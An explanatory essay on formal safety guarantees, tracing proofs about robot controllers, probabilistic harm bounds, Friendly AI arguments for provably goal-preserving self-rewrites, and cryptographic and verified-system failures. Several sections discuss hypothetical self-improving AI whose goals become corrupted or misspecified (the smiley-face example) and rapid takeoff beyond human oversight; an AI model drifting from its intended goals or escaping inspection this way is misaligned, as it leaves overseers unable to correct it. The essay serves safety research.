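# From absolute proof to quantitative harm bounds in AI safety guarantees

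## What does it mean to guarantee that an AI system is safe?

A safety guarantee for an AI system is a claim about the system's safety, derived from stated assumptions by stated rules. An absolute guarantee rules out a harm, while a probabilistic one sets an upper limit on its probability. Engineers have long used both kinds, for example in aircraft controllers and medical devices. AI developers mostly rely on testing instead. Staff and outside "red teams" try to make a system misbehave, and the developer fixes the problems they find.

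Testing can expose failures but cannot show that none remain. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ChatGPT, which OpenAI evaluated for several months and whose safeguards users got around within a day of its public release. A guarantee is meant to cover the cases that nobody tried, but it depends on assumptions. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda for the field, formal verification provides "a 100% guarantee given specified assumptions", but the methods of the time could not give strong assurance about the behaviour of the most advanced AI systems. Most of the difficulty lies in the assumptions, as the example of a much simpler machine shows.

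### A robot arm in a marked area

As an example, a robot arm on a workbench must keep its tip inside a rectangle painted on the bench. We consider only one edge, since the other three work the same way. Every *T* seconds, a controller measures the distance *d* between the tip and the edge and sets the speed *v* at which the tip moves towards it until the next measurement.

A specification is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do. For this arm, it is that *d* ≥ 0 at every moment. A world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. Here it consists of three assumptions: the measurement of *d* is exact, the tip moves at exactly the speed set, and the controller never takes longer than *T* seconds to act again. Therefore, *t* seconds after a measurement, the tip is at distance *d* − *vt*.

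Suppose the controller never sets *v* higher than *d*/*T*. A proof is a chain of steps, each of which follows logically from the assumptions or from earlier steps, and the proof that this rule keeps the tip inside the rectangle is short. Within an interval, *t* is at most *T*, so the distance is at least *d* − (*d*/*T*)·*T*, which is zero. A tip that starts an interval inside the rectangle therefore ends it inside, and so starts the next one inside. By induction, the tip stays inside in every later interval, however long the arm runs.

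The verifier is the procedure that establishes how well a system meets its specification under the world model. Here, a person can do this by hand. For real machines, software usually checks each step, and computer scientists call the whole process formal verification.

In *Certifying the Safe Design of a Virtual Fixture Control Algorithm*, Kouskoulas, Renshaw and colleagues (2013) examined the safety of a robot for surgery at the base of the skull. The surgeon and the robot hold the instrument together. Before the operation, the surgeon marks off a safe volume with flat boundaries. The robot resists the instrument as it nears a boundary and stops it at the boundary. The robot's builders had already tested it on a cadaver. Kouskoulas and colleagues wanted to know whether an instrument that starts inside the safe volume stays there for every possible movement of the surgeon's hand.

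Their first model assumed that the controller reacts instantly, and they used it to prove the design safe for a single boundary. The real controller could take up to 18.2 milliseconds to react. An instrument moving at 100 millimetres a second, for example, travels 1.8 millimetres in that time, so it could cross a slowing zone thinner than that before the controller reacted. The team added the delay to the model and made the controller look ahead. They then found a counterexample in which two boundaries met at an acute angle and the correction for one could push the instrument across the other. They redesigned the controller again to remove the fault, and proved the new version safe for any number of boundaries in any position. That proof has 156,024 steps, which a laptop checks in 70 minutes.

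The first proof was correct, but it was about a robot without delay, and the robot in the operating room had a delay.

### Three claims about the arm

Somebody who vouches for the arm on the workbench might mean any of these:

1. The tip never leaves the rectangle, provided the arm moves as the model describes.
2. The tip leaves the rectangle in at most 1 run in 10,000, provided the model's probabilities are right.
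3. The tip leaves the rectangle in at most some stated fraction of real runs, counting the chance that the model is wrong.

The induction above establishes "never", but a figure such as "1 in 10,000" requires probabilities in the model. Suppose the speed limiter fails in 1 run in 100, and so does an emergency brake behind it. The tip can get out only when both fail. If the two failures are independent, the chance of both is 1/100 × 1/100, or 1 in 10,000. Dalrymple and colleagues describe the same multiplication as part of fault-tree analysis, a standard safety engineering technique. If the limiter and the brake share a power supply, however, the failures are not independent, because one outage can disable both, and the true figure could be as high as 1 in 100.

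Ayub and Hasan have published fuller calculations of this sort for surgical robots. *Formal Probabilistic Analysis of a Virtual Fixture Control Algorithm* (2017) uses a program called PRISM to analyse how an instrument might end up outside its boundary. A longer version, *Formal probabilistic analysis of a surgical robot control algorithm* (2018), describes the model as a discrete-time Markov chain, in which the system moves from state to state with fixed probabilities. The chain covers both the control algorithm and its surroundings. PRISM computes what follows from those probabilities but does not check whether they match an operating room.

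Suppose the tip crosses the painted line. This doesn't disprove the "never" claim, which is that the tip stays inside if the arm moves as described. The crossing shows only that the arm did not move as described. It doesn't disprove the "1 in 10,000" claim either, because that claim is also about a model. Either this was the rare run or the model's probabilities were off. But failures in real runs do count against the claim about real runs, whatever their cause. If the stated fraction is 1 in 1,000 and the tip gets out in 50 of the next 1,000 runs, that claim is almost certainly false.

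seL4 is a small operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof. Its developers' *What the Proofs Assume* lists what they take for granted, including correctly working hardware and about 340 lines of hand-written low-level code, and adds that even with proof "there are no absolute guarantees about the physical world". The specification can also leave out something that matters. The seL4 developers write elsewhere that proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". The workbench specification mentions only the tip, so an elbow that swings out and hits a bystander does not violate it.

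### Getting from the model to the world

To turn a claim about the model into one about real runs, someone has to put a number on the model's being wrong. Call it *m*, the probability that the model fails to describe a given run, and assume the worst, that the tip gets out every time this happens. If the bound inside the model is *p*, then:

chance of leaving ≤ *p*(1 − *m*) + *m*

With *p* at 1 in 10,000 and *m* at 1 in 100, the result is 1.01%. An outright proof that brings *p* to zero lowers the result only to 1.00%. Going from "very rarely" to "never" may have taken years of work, but it hardly changes the figure for real runs. Halving *m* would have lowered that figure by about fifty times as much.

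The guarantee also weakens the longer the system runs. Dalrymple and colleagues show that if a property has been proved over *n* steps, and the model goes wrong with probability at most *q* at each step, then the property holds in reality with probability at least (1 − *q*)ⁿ. If *q* is one in a million and each step lasts 18.2 milliseconds, as it does for the surgical robot, the assured probability is still 99% after three minutes (roughly 10,000 steps) but falls to 37% after five hours (roughly a million steps). The real system may do far better than that, but the proof guarantees only 37%.

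*q* and *m* come from measurement and judgement, because the proof does not supply them either, and the measurements can be limited. *A general-purpose safe manipulator planning framework for diverse environments without retraining* (Long, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner for a humanoid robot's arm that certifies each movement before the arm makes it. The certificate guarantees that the arm will hit nothing provided its tip stays within 1 centimetre of where the controller sends it. The team measured this 1-centimetre limit on the robot and thickened every obstacle in the model by the same amount. The robot then picked up an object, pressed a lift button and harvested a berry, once each, without a collision.

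If the three trials are treated as repeats of the same test, three clean runs are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with a true failure rate as high as 63%. Supporting "1 in 10,000" by counting alone would take about 30,000 clean runs in a row. Nearly all the assurance here therefore comes from the proof and the measured centimetre, not the trials. *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks* (Tang and Althoff, 2024) sets a stricter condition for carrying a safety proof over to a real robot: the range of behaviour that the model allows must enclose every measurement so far. This rules out models that the existing data contradict, but the next measurement could still fall outside the model's range.

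### Learning which model is right

Data can shift belief between rival models as well as pass or fail a single one. Suppose an engineer has two hypotheses about the arm. Either its gears are sound and the tip gets out in 1 run in 10,000, or they are worn and it gets out in 1 run in 100. The prior is the probability the engineer gives each hypothesis before looking at the data, here 90% for sound and 10% for worn. The arm then makes 100 runs, and the tip stays inside every time. The posterior, or probability of a hypothesis after the data, is proportional to its prior times the probability of the data under that hypothesis. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) states this rule and builds its harm bounds on it.

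| Hypothesis | Prior | Chance of 100 clean runs | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound gears (1 in 10,000) | 0.90 | 0.990 | 0.891 | 0.961 |
| Worn gears (1 in 100) | 0.10 | 0.366 | 0.037 | 0.039 |

Dividing each product by the sum of the two gives the last column. The chance that the tip gets out on the next run is then 0.961 × 1/10,000 + 0.039 × 1/100, or about 1 in 2,000. That is five times the figure for sound gears, even though the engineer is 96% sure that the gears are sound, because the small chance of wear contributes most of the risk.

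The answer also depends on the prior. An engineer who started at 50% for each hypothesis would, after the same 100 runs, put the probability of wear at 27% and the risk at about 1 in 360. The table also leaves out the hypothesis that a mounting bolt is loose, so the calculation can't assign it a probability, however many runs there are.

Knightian uncertainty is uncertainty for which no single probability can be justified, for example when nobody can say how likely a passer-by is to bump the bench. Dalrymple and colleagues would let the model include a set of things the passer-by might do, and have the verifier check the specification against each one.

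### From Friendly AI to harm bounds

The first people to seek strong assurance about advanced AI wanted something close to a guarantee that it would never cause harm. In 2001 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, published *Creating Friendly AI*, about a self-improving AI whose goals would be, and stay, good for humanity. In later writings he looked to mathematical proof to keep such a system sound as it rewrote itself. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, spent much of the 2010s on the underlying mathematics, including how a system could trust a successor that reasons as it does, and what probability to give an unproved mathematical statement. MIRI had already conceded in 2013, in *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*, that nobody can be fully certain of the specification or the proof. In 2024 Dalrymple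 and colleagues gave the name "guaranteed safe AI" to approaches that combine a world model, a specification and a verifier to produce a quantitative guarantee. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency backs related work through its £59 million *Safeguarded AI* programme, which in May 2026 moved its focus from physical applications such as supply chains to verification tools and cybersecurity. Over the same period, researchers have also worked on harm bounds, which are upper limits on the probability of a specified harm. A 2024 paper by Bengio, Cohen and colleagues bounds the risk of an action when the true model is unknown. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor.

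Even in this latest result, Bengio and colleagues prove safety only relative to the posterior. They acknowledge that their theorems do not settle whether the posterior recognises the relevant hazards. The bound perhaps accounts for a great many faults, but it may still miss an important one. It does give engineers a number that they can, at least in principle, calculate, compare with a limit, and revise when new data come in. A proof that an AI will stay good for humanity would be far more valuable, but nobody has been able to write down its specification.

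## Why did Friendly AI writers want mathematical proof?

Yudkowsky expected an advanced AI to improve itself by rewriting its own code, perhaps a great many times. He wanted proof mainly so that the risk of the AI losing its original goals would not grow with every rewrite. Some of his phrases suggest he wanted certainty about the outcome, but in his fuller explanations he asked for less.

Yudkowsky (2001) considers perfect safety as a design exercise in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. The designers of perfect software would know that it was perfectly reliable, for reasons they could easily explain to people who don't program. A perfect Friendly AI "creates zero risk" and would do the right thing even if one of its programmers had misunderstood what that was. Yudkowsky then drops the exercise, writing "We now depart from the realms of perfection." He adds in a footnote that even the programmer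 of a perfect Friendly AI would keep a "professionally paranoid awareness of the risks".

The book also rejects any safeguard that depends on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false. Such a safeguard might work for a while, but Yudkowsky thought it would fail as the AI improved. Safety would have to come from goals that survived those improvements.

### Ten steps or ten thousand

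In a mailing-list comment of September 2005, which MIRI later reprinted, Yudkowsky explained what proof could contribute, using processor design as his example. No known algorithm could prove a processor correct on its own within the age of the universe, but if people choose the intermediate results, called lemmas, a machine can verify the whole proof. What matters about such a proof, he wrote, "is not that it's certain", since the axioms, or starting assumptions, might contradict one another without anybody knowing. If they don't, a proof with ten thousand steps is no less reliable than one with ten.

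People checking a proof by eye are more likely to make a mistake the longer the proof is. A careful reader who made a mistake on one step in 10,000 would have about a 1 in 6 million chance of checking all 156,024 steps of the surgical robot's proof without a mistake. A proof-checking program applies the same few rules at every step, so if the rules are sound and the program works, a long proof is as reliable as a short one.

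Yudkowsky hoped for "provably correct rewrites, like provably correct CPUs". In the induction about the robot arm, for example, the first version of the AI has the right goals and a proof shows that each rewrite preserves them, so the millionth version has them too.

Suppose an AI rewrites itself without proof that its goals will survive, and each rewrite has an independent one-in-a-million chance of corrupting them. A corrupted AI is unlikely to repair itself, because it judges the next rewrite by its corrupted goals. The chance that the original goals survive *n* rewrites is therefore (1 − 1/1,000,000)ⁿ, which is about 37% after a million rewrites.

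Rewrites that have been proved could all fail together if the proofs rest on wrong axioms or definitions. The table is based on a 5% chance of such an error, chosen only for illustration, and on the assumption that the goals are lost whenever it happens.

| Number of rewrites | Goals survive: independent one-in-a-million risks | Goals survive: proofs with one shared 5% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 95% |
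| 10,000 | 99.0% | 95% |
| 100,000 | 90.5% | 95% |
| 1,000,000 | 36.8% | 95% |
| 10,000,000 | 0.005% | 95% |

With these figures, proof is the better choice only for an AI that will rewrite itself more than about 51,000 times. The argument also doesn't establish how large the shared risk is. If the chance of bad axioms were 60%, a million unproved rewrites would be about as safe as a million proved ones.

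Testing could in principle match the 95%, but each rewrite would then need a risk of no more than about 1 in 20 million. To show this by test counts alone, engineers would have to run about 60 million tests without a failure on every rewrite. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013), a draft paper on AIs that build successors with the same goals, rejects statistical testing for any change that could cause a catastrophe. According to its introduction, the aim of proof is to avoid adding a significant independent risk of catastrophe at each self-modification, rather than to achieve "some chimera of absolute safety-feeling".

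Yudkowsky's condition in 2005 was that the axioms be consistent, while the condition in the 2013 draft is that they be true of the things they describe. The later condition is the one that matters here. The first model of the surgical robot, for example, was consistent but false, because it left out the controller's delay.

### How much depends on independence

The 37% figure assumes that the risks are independent and stay the same size. If all the failures came from a single flaw in the testing method, and that flaw had a one-in-a-million chance of existing, a million rewrites would be no riskier than one. If the AI instead became more careful as it improved, so that each rewrite halved the chance of an error in the next, the total risk would stay below 2 in a million however many rewrites it made. Nobody knows which of these patterns a real self-improving AI would follow, and proof is attractive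 partly because it would make that question matter less.

Yudkowsky did not think people could count on having time to catch a corrupted AI and restore an earlier version. In a series of blog posts, he and the economist Robin Hanson debated whether a single AI could very quickly improve itself far beyond human level (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2008). In his post of 3 December, he compared such rapid improvement to a nuclear accident in which the output of neutrons doubles in a tenth of a second. He feared that programmers with little insight into intelligence would build an AI that improved itself through crude but very fast changes.

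Yudkowsky's alternative was an AI that was built by people who understood intelligence well and that modified itself "with deterministic precision". Its changes would be "provably correct or provably noncatastrophic", and he saw no other way to hit such a narrow target. A provably noncatastrophic rewrite could presumably waste memory, as long as it left the AI's goals unchanged. Yudkowsky accepted that precision would slow such an AI down, because it would sometimes have to put off an improvement when nobody had verified its goal system well enough.

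Hanson replied that the "mere ability to find models wherein an explosion happens" is little evidence that one will. This disagreement affects how important proof is. If people could inspect the AI after every 1,000 rewrites and reliably undo any damage, the risk would reach only 0.1% before each inspection. Proof would still be useful, but much less important. If the AI made all million rewrites before anyone could inspect it, the 37% figure would apply.

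### What the proofs would be about

Suppose an AI chooses between plans by scoring each one, and it is going to replace its scoring routine with a faster one. The theorem to prove is that the old and new routines give the same score to every possible plan. This theorem is about two pieces of code, so proving it wouldn't show what happens when the AI carries out the highest-scoring plan, or whether a high score is good for anybody.

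The robot arm's specification concerned the position of a physical object, so the world model had to describe measurement, motion and delay. A proof about scoring routines needs a model of the processor that runs them. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff rely on this difference. Logic describes a computer chip well because the chip is built to be highly deterministic, but they call the form of logic they use a poor fit for most environments outside a chip.

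The formal model of such a system at the time was the Gödel machine, proposed by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. It is a computer that rewrites any part of its own code as soon as it finds a proof that the rewrite is useful. Its axioms describe its hardware, its initial code and its utility function, which is a formula for how good an outcome is. "Useful" means useful according to that formula, which the proof takes as given.

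MIRI similarly thinks that if Yudkowsky ever spoke of "provably friendly" AI, he probably meant proofs about the AI's internal structure that would increase confidence in its friendliness, not proofs about its behaviour in the physical world. The proofs might cover only part of the AI. In one design MIRI mentions, only the top layer, which controls the rest, would be simple enough to verify.

In a 2013 post, MIRI reported that critics often accused Yudkowsky of the stronger claim, advocating "provably friendly" AI, although it could not find him using the phrase. Its staff tried to avoid such phrases because readers often took them to mean a 100% guarantee. A reader then sent in several passages that might have caused the confusion, and MIRI added them to the post in October 2014. In October 2008, Yudkowsky had written "provably correct Friendly AI" in a post without explaining it, and in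 a blog comment that month he wrote of a "Friendly AI that (provably correctly) self-improves". The comment fits MIRI's reading, since "provably correctly" describes how the AI improves itself. The phrase in his post can be read either way, so the critics' mistake was understandable.

### Which failures would proof stop?

Proof works best against small errors that build up. Suppose the faster scoring routine gives a different score from the old one for one plan in a billion. Ordinary tests would almost certainly miss this. The next version would inherit the error and might add another, until the scores no longer measured what the programmers intended. A proof that both routines give the same score for every plan rules out the first error.

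Proof also preserves a wrong specification. In the December 2008 post, Yudkowsky describes an AI that learns to value happiness from pictures of smiling people, and then fills the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. If its first version scored plans by the number of smiles, then after a million proved rewrites a far more powerful machine would have the same goal and could do much more harm.

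Faulty hardware can defeat the argument in two ways. If a design flaw makes a chip multiply certain numbers wrongly, the axiom that it multiplies correctly is false. This is a shared failure, the kind that the 5% in the table represents. Random faults, however, can occur at any rewrite. Suppose a memory error lets a bad change past the proof checker once in a billion rewrites. This adds only 0.1% to the risk over a million rewrites, but over a billion, the chance of at least one such error is 63%. The risk again compounds with each rewrite, which proof was supposed to prevent.

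Engineers can reduce random faults by checking everything twice, but both checks might fail for the same reason, like the arm's limiter and brake.

An AI can also change by learning, without rewriting its code. One reader of the 2013 draft proposed an AI with unchangeable reasoning and goals and a separate store of beliefs that it could update. The same reader saw a problem with this design: the goals make sense only in light of certain beliefs. An AI told to protect people, for example, needs beliefs about what a person is. If those beliefs change, its behaviour may change even though its code is the same and a proof about that code still holds.

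The 2013 draft accordingly claims only that proof might help with certain types of self-modification, during some stages of an AI's development. MIRI's slogan from the same year was bolder, saying that an AI with a proof of correctness "might work" and one without "definitely won't work". The argument supports "might", but "definitely" goes too far, at least on the figures used here, because an unproved AI still has a 37% chance of keeping its goals through a million rewrites. Few people would stake humanity's future on that chance, and even reaching it requires every rewrite to be extremely reliable.

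### What would an AI lose by insisting on proof?

Many good changes may have no proof. The cryptographer Wei Dai (2005) pointed out in *mathematical reasoning*, a message posted the same month as Yudkowsky's comment, that people in his field rely heavily on unproved mathematics. Nobody has proved that the ciphers in use are hard to break, and many important code-breaking methods have no proof of correctness either. An AI that accepted only proved improvements might have to do without methods as useful as these.

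Dai also saw that a machine of Schmidhuber's type might be unable to correct some of its own mistakes. Its first program makes decisions that depend, explicitly or implicitly, on assumptions about unproved mathematical statements. The machine can drop such an assumption only if it proves that doing so will not make its results worse, which requires proving the assumption false. If the first program assumes that a weak cipher is secure, the machine must keep that assumption until it can prove otherwise, however strong the evidence of weakness. Dai doubted that even a far more powerful AI could settle every mathematical question that mattered in practice, because some natural questions may have no answer that follows from the usual axioms.

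Danielle Fong, commenting on Yudkowsky's blog posts, raised a different problem. Yudkowsky had written that a cleanly designed AI could make "a billion sequential upgrades" to itself with guarantees of correctness. Fong agreed that one could more or less prove what a change does to a single part, such as a much larger memory. But the part also has to work with the rest of the AI, in surroundings that nobody can fully predict. A memory that stores and returns every item correctly might still make the AI worse at its task, for instance by giving it too much irrelevant detail. The objection is strongest against proofs that a change is an improvement. Yudkowsky's weaker condition, that a change is provably not catastrophic, partly avoids it, although someone still has to define a catastrophe in terms of the code.

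Logic itself also poses a difficulty. *AI reflection problem*, an online summary of the puzzle, explains that a system that assumes whatever it can prove is true can then prove anything, including contradictions. An AI therefore cannot straightforwardly prove that its own proofs are trustworthy, or those of a successor that reasons as it does. Yudkowsky called this "a very deep AI challenge" in a 2004 message about the Gödel machine, and in August 2008 he published a post titled *You Provably Can't Trust Yourself* (Yudkowsky, 2008). By 2013 he and Herreshoff had found partial ways around the problem for an AI that reasons by logic alone, but they had no satisfactory rule for an AI that has to weigh probabilities when it decides whether to rewrite itself.

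## How can a system that was proved safe still cause harm?

Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director at the time, wrote the October 2013 post in which MIRI conceded that nobody can be fully certain of a specification or a proof. Most of his evidence came from cryptography, where designers had published security proofs since 1979 and attackers had broken some of the systems anyway. His cases point to two other weaknesses as well, which makes four gaps between a proof and safety:

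- An assumption is false. A calculation for the robot arm might treat the limiter and the brake as independent when a single power cut disables both.
- The specification omits something. The arm's tip stays inside the rectangle while its elbow hits a bystander.
- The proof contains an error. Somebody overlooks a case, and the theorem does not follow from the assumptions.
- The physical system departs from its description. The first model of the surgical robot left out the controller's delay.

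A wrong description of a machine is technically another false assumption. It is worth treating separately from an unproved mathematical statement because engineers can check the description by measuring the machine, but they can't use measurement to settle whether the statement is true.

### Secure if factoring is hard

Michael Rabin's 1979 encryption scheme was an early system with a security proof. The owner of a key picks two large prime numbers, keeps them secret and publishes their product, *n*. To encrypt a number, the sender squares it, divides by *n* and sends the remainder. The owner recovers the number by taking a square root of that remainder, which is easy for anyone who knows the two primes.

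Rabin proved that a fast way of finding such roots would also be a fast way of splitting *n* into its primes. Suppose *n* is 77. An attacker picks 10, whose square leaves the remainder 23, and feeds 23 to the root-finding method. Because 23 has four square roots (10, 32, 45 and 67) and the input doesn't show which one the attacker picked, the method will return 32 or 45 about half the time. If it returns 45, for example, the attacker subtracts 10 to get 35, then finds the largest number that divides both 35 and 77, which is 7. Dividing 77 by 7 gives the other secret prime, 11. If the method returns 10 or 67, the attacker tries again with another number.

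The theorem therefore has the form "if factoring is hard, then breaking this scheme is hard". Nobody has proved that factoring is hard. If somebody discovered a fast way to factor, or built a large enough quantum computer, Rabin's proof would still be correct, but his scheme would no longer be secure.

### Two assumptions that failed in 2026

Computer scientists rely on unproved assumptions in the same way when they argue that a problem has no fast solution. One of the best known is the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. It concerns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT, which has *n* variables, each either true or false, and a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The task is to find out whether some setting of the variables meets every condition. Trying all the settings takes about 2ⁿ steps. A better algorithm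 may take fewer, but according to the hypothesis there is some constant *c* above zero for which every algorithm needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps.

Researchers derived many other results from this hypothesis and a stronger version of it. For example, if the stronger version is true, no algorithm can be much faster than the standard one at computing the edit distance between two texts (the smallest number of single-letter changes that turn one into the other). In Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote that nobody could be completely confident of such assumptions, but that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them soon.

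AI disproved both ten years later. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that its model had found an algorithm whose exponent grows in proportion to *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*). This grows more slowly than *n*, so for large enough puzzles the algorithm is faster than 2ᶜⁿ however small *c* is. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) contains a separate refutation. A Claude model had found its core on 16 October without human input. Both companies produced proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. Two researchers posted simpler proofs within days, and Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reported a simpler refutation in late November.

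A theorem of the form "if the hypothesis is true, this problem is hard" is still correct, but its premise is false, so it no longer gives a reason to think the problem is hard. The problem may still be hard, as Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), but someone would have to show this another way.

No practical computation became faster. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used the original paper's parameters to calculate when the algorithm starts to beat trying every setting of the variables. For the version that achieves the main result, the puzzle must have at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

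The second case, which had practical consequences, involves HAWK, a digital signature scheme that was a candidate for a US government standard. It is meant to let people verify where a message came from even if attackers have quantum computers. Its security depends on the difficulty of the Lattice Isomorphism Problem, which is roughly to find the rotation that turns one grid of points in many dimensions into another. Earlier researchers had proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in the grid could mount an attack, but they had not established whether anyone could find one in HAWK's grid.

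Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found and exploited such a symmetry. HAWK had survived two years of expert review, and the attack took about 60 hours to develop. It halves the effective key size. For the smallest version, HAWK-256, the expected number of steps needed to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸. At a billion steps a second, a computer would have needed about 585 years before the attack and would now need less than five minutes. Anthropic shared the attack with HAWK's designers in June, before publishing it. Nobody had deployed HAWK, and attacks on its larger keys remain impractical.

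The attack on HAWK still takes exponential time, so it is consistent with the assumption that the problem is exponentially hard. Meanwhile, the Exponential Time Hypothesis turned out to be false without making any real puzzle easier. A user's protection depends on how many steps an attack takes at the key size in use, and an assumption about very large inputs does not provide that number.

Both cases also affect how much to trust an assumption that experts have failed to refute. When only people were looking for flaws, twenty-seven years without a refutation was some evidence for the assumption. It is probably weaker evidence now, at least until AI systems have also tried hard to refute the assumption and failed.

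### Attacks outside the definition

Rabin's theorem concerns an attacker who has only the published number and encrypted messages. Ron Rivest, one of the inventors of the RSA encryption system, soon pointed out that the system is in danger if the attacker can also trick the owner into decrypting a chosen number. In the example with 77, the attacker sends 23 and the owner sends back 45. The owner has now served as the root-finding method in the security proof, so the attacker can use the proof's arithmetic to find the secret primes.

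In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher broke an early version of RSA using its error messages. Servers reported when a message was badly formed, so an attacker could send many altered copies of an intercepted message and learn a little about the original from each reply. The designers had thought of error messages as a convenience, so they left them out of their account of what an attacker could learn.

Koblitz and Menezes, in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, attribute such cases to inadequate definitions of security. Their examples include padding, the extra data that brings a message to a standard length, and side channels, which are physical signals such as a computer's power use. Muehlhauser likewise notes that attackers have recovered secrets by statistically analyzing a device's power use. A security proof can be correct and still not rule out such an attack, because power use does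 not appear in the proof.

### Wrong proofs of true and false theorems

Sometimes the proof itself is wrong. In 2007 Alexandra Boldyreva and colleagues presented a new kind of digital signature called OMS, with a proof of its security. Two years later Hwang and colleagues showed that OMS was easy to break. The four-page proof of one theorem contained an error that nobody had noticed.

Mathematicians make such mistakes fairly often, but the mistakes seem to matter less than one might expect. Gwern's *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* collects anecdotes in which the proof was wrong but the theorem was true. The German publishers of David Hilbert's collected papers, for example, hired Olga Taussky-Todd to correct the errors. Over three years, she repaired all but one of the papers without major changes to their theorems. Ralph Boas, an editor of *Mathematical Reviews*, reportedly thought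 that most new results were true but that perhaps half their proofs were wrong.

These are anecdotes, and the pattern probably does not carry over to safety. A mathematician usually tries to prove something that several kinds of evidence already support, but a developer who wants to release a system has other reasons to hope that a safety theorem is true. With OMS, both the proof and the security claim were wrong.

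In an early online discussion of Friendly AI, one participant feared that people would accept a design as safe and then find that the proof, or its definition of safety, was wrong. He noted that cryptographers were still making both mistakes after decades of practice, and that AI researchers might not have decades. Another participant objected that proofs of an algorithm's correctness seem to fail less often than proofs of security. The first agreed, and suggested that this was because people can test algorithms and discard bad ones before trying to prove them correct, and because "correct" is easier to define than "secure". He thought friendliness would be even harder than security to test for and to define. Neither participant had failure rates, so the comparison is only a judgement, but both reasons are good ones. In particular, nobody can repeatedly test superintelligent AIs and discard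 the hostile ones.

### The chip that the model left out

A proof about software is a proof about a mathematical model of the software and the computer that runs it. In *BP: Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects*, Murray and van Oorschot (2018) examine what such models leave out. One common assumption is that a memory cell changes only when a program writes to it. Row-hammer attacks violate this assumption by repeatedly accessing one row of cells, which can flip bits in neighboring rows because of a physical weakness in memory chips. The proof is still valid for the model, but the machine no longer behaves as the model assumes.

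In November 2012, the makers of seL4, the verified operating-system kernel, completed a proof that it prevents certain unwanted flows of information between programs that should be isolated from each other. The proof took 3.5 person-years of work. They warned that it could miss leaks through parts of a processor that the kernel never reads, and gave the example of a hypothetical faulty version of seL4 for a new type of chip. Less than a month after they wrote this, their colleague Anna Lyons found such a leak on a type of chip for which they had already verified seL4. The processor keeps a small record of certain memory operations, which the kernel did not clear when switching between programs, so one program could conceivably have used it to signal to another. The team had left this record out of their model of the chip because the kernel does not use it. They then worked through a fuller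 model of the processor to look for similar leaks.

Sometimes people know from the start that the system they use won't meet a proof's assumptions. seL4's information-flow theorem applies only if the user turns off the delivery of interrupts (signals from devices) to application programs. Many users need their programs to receive interrupts. If they leave delivery on, the theorem gives them no assurance, even about memory isolation, which very likely still works. Murray and van Oorschot call proof a brittle form of assurance because, once a single assumption fails, it is hard to tell how much of the guarantee remains.

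Researchers may also change a system to make it easier to prove secure. Benjamin Dowling and Kenneth Paterson analysed WireGuard, a protocol for private network connections, and added a message to it so that standard proof techniques would work. Their proof applies to the modified version and does not establish whether the original was secure.

### Sixteen bugs in verified systems

These cases could be unusual. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate over a network. Each came with a machine-checked proof, but reading and testing the code revealed 16 bugs across the three. Some could crash a server or return wrong results to users, and some invalidated the guarantees that the proofs were meant to provide.

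The faults lay in three places: the specifications, the auxiliary tools such as verifiers, and the "shim layer", unverified code that connects the verified program to the operating system. MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of lecture notes on the paper, mentions a specification that might be too weak, for example because it leaves open whether the system may carry out the same request twice. If a shim mishandles network messages, the proof rests on a false assumption about the surrounding software. A faulty verification tool is more serious, because it might accept an invalid proof.

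The team also spent more than eight months looking for bugs in the protocols, the verified rules by which the computers coordinate, and found none. Faria (2017) pointed out this result on a mailing list for safety engineers, in the thread *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, because a summary of the 16 bugs alone could mislead. Unverified distributed systems do have known protocol bugs. Jones (2017), replying in the same thread, argued that the comparison should instead be with systems on which engineers had spent the same resources using other techniques.

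Jones's objection is fair as a point about how to spend a budget. But the study also suggests that the proofs worked where they applied, since all 16 bugs were in parts that the proofs took on trust. Gerwin Klein made a similar point about seL4, whose proof lets a reviewer set aside 7,500 lines of code and concentrate on the assumptions. For an advanced AI, those assumptions would include a description of the world in which it acts, so reviewers would have far more left to check.

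### What machine checking in Lean removes

In Lean, a person or an AI writes a mathematical statement and a proof, and a program called the kernel checks that every step follows. The kernel is as reliable on the millionth step as on the first, which is why Yudkowsky wanted proofs of this kind. If someone had tried to write the faulty OMS proof in Lean, the kernel would have rejected it because of the missing reasoning.

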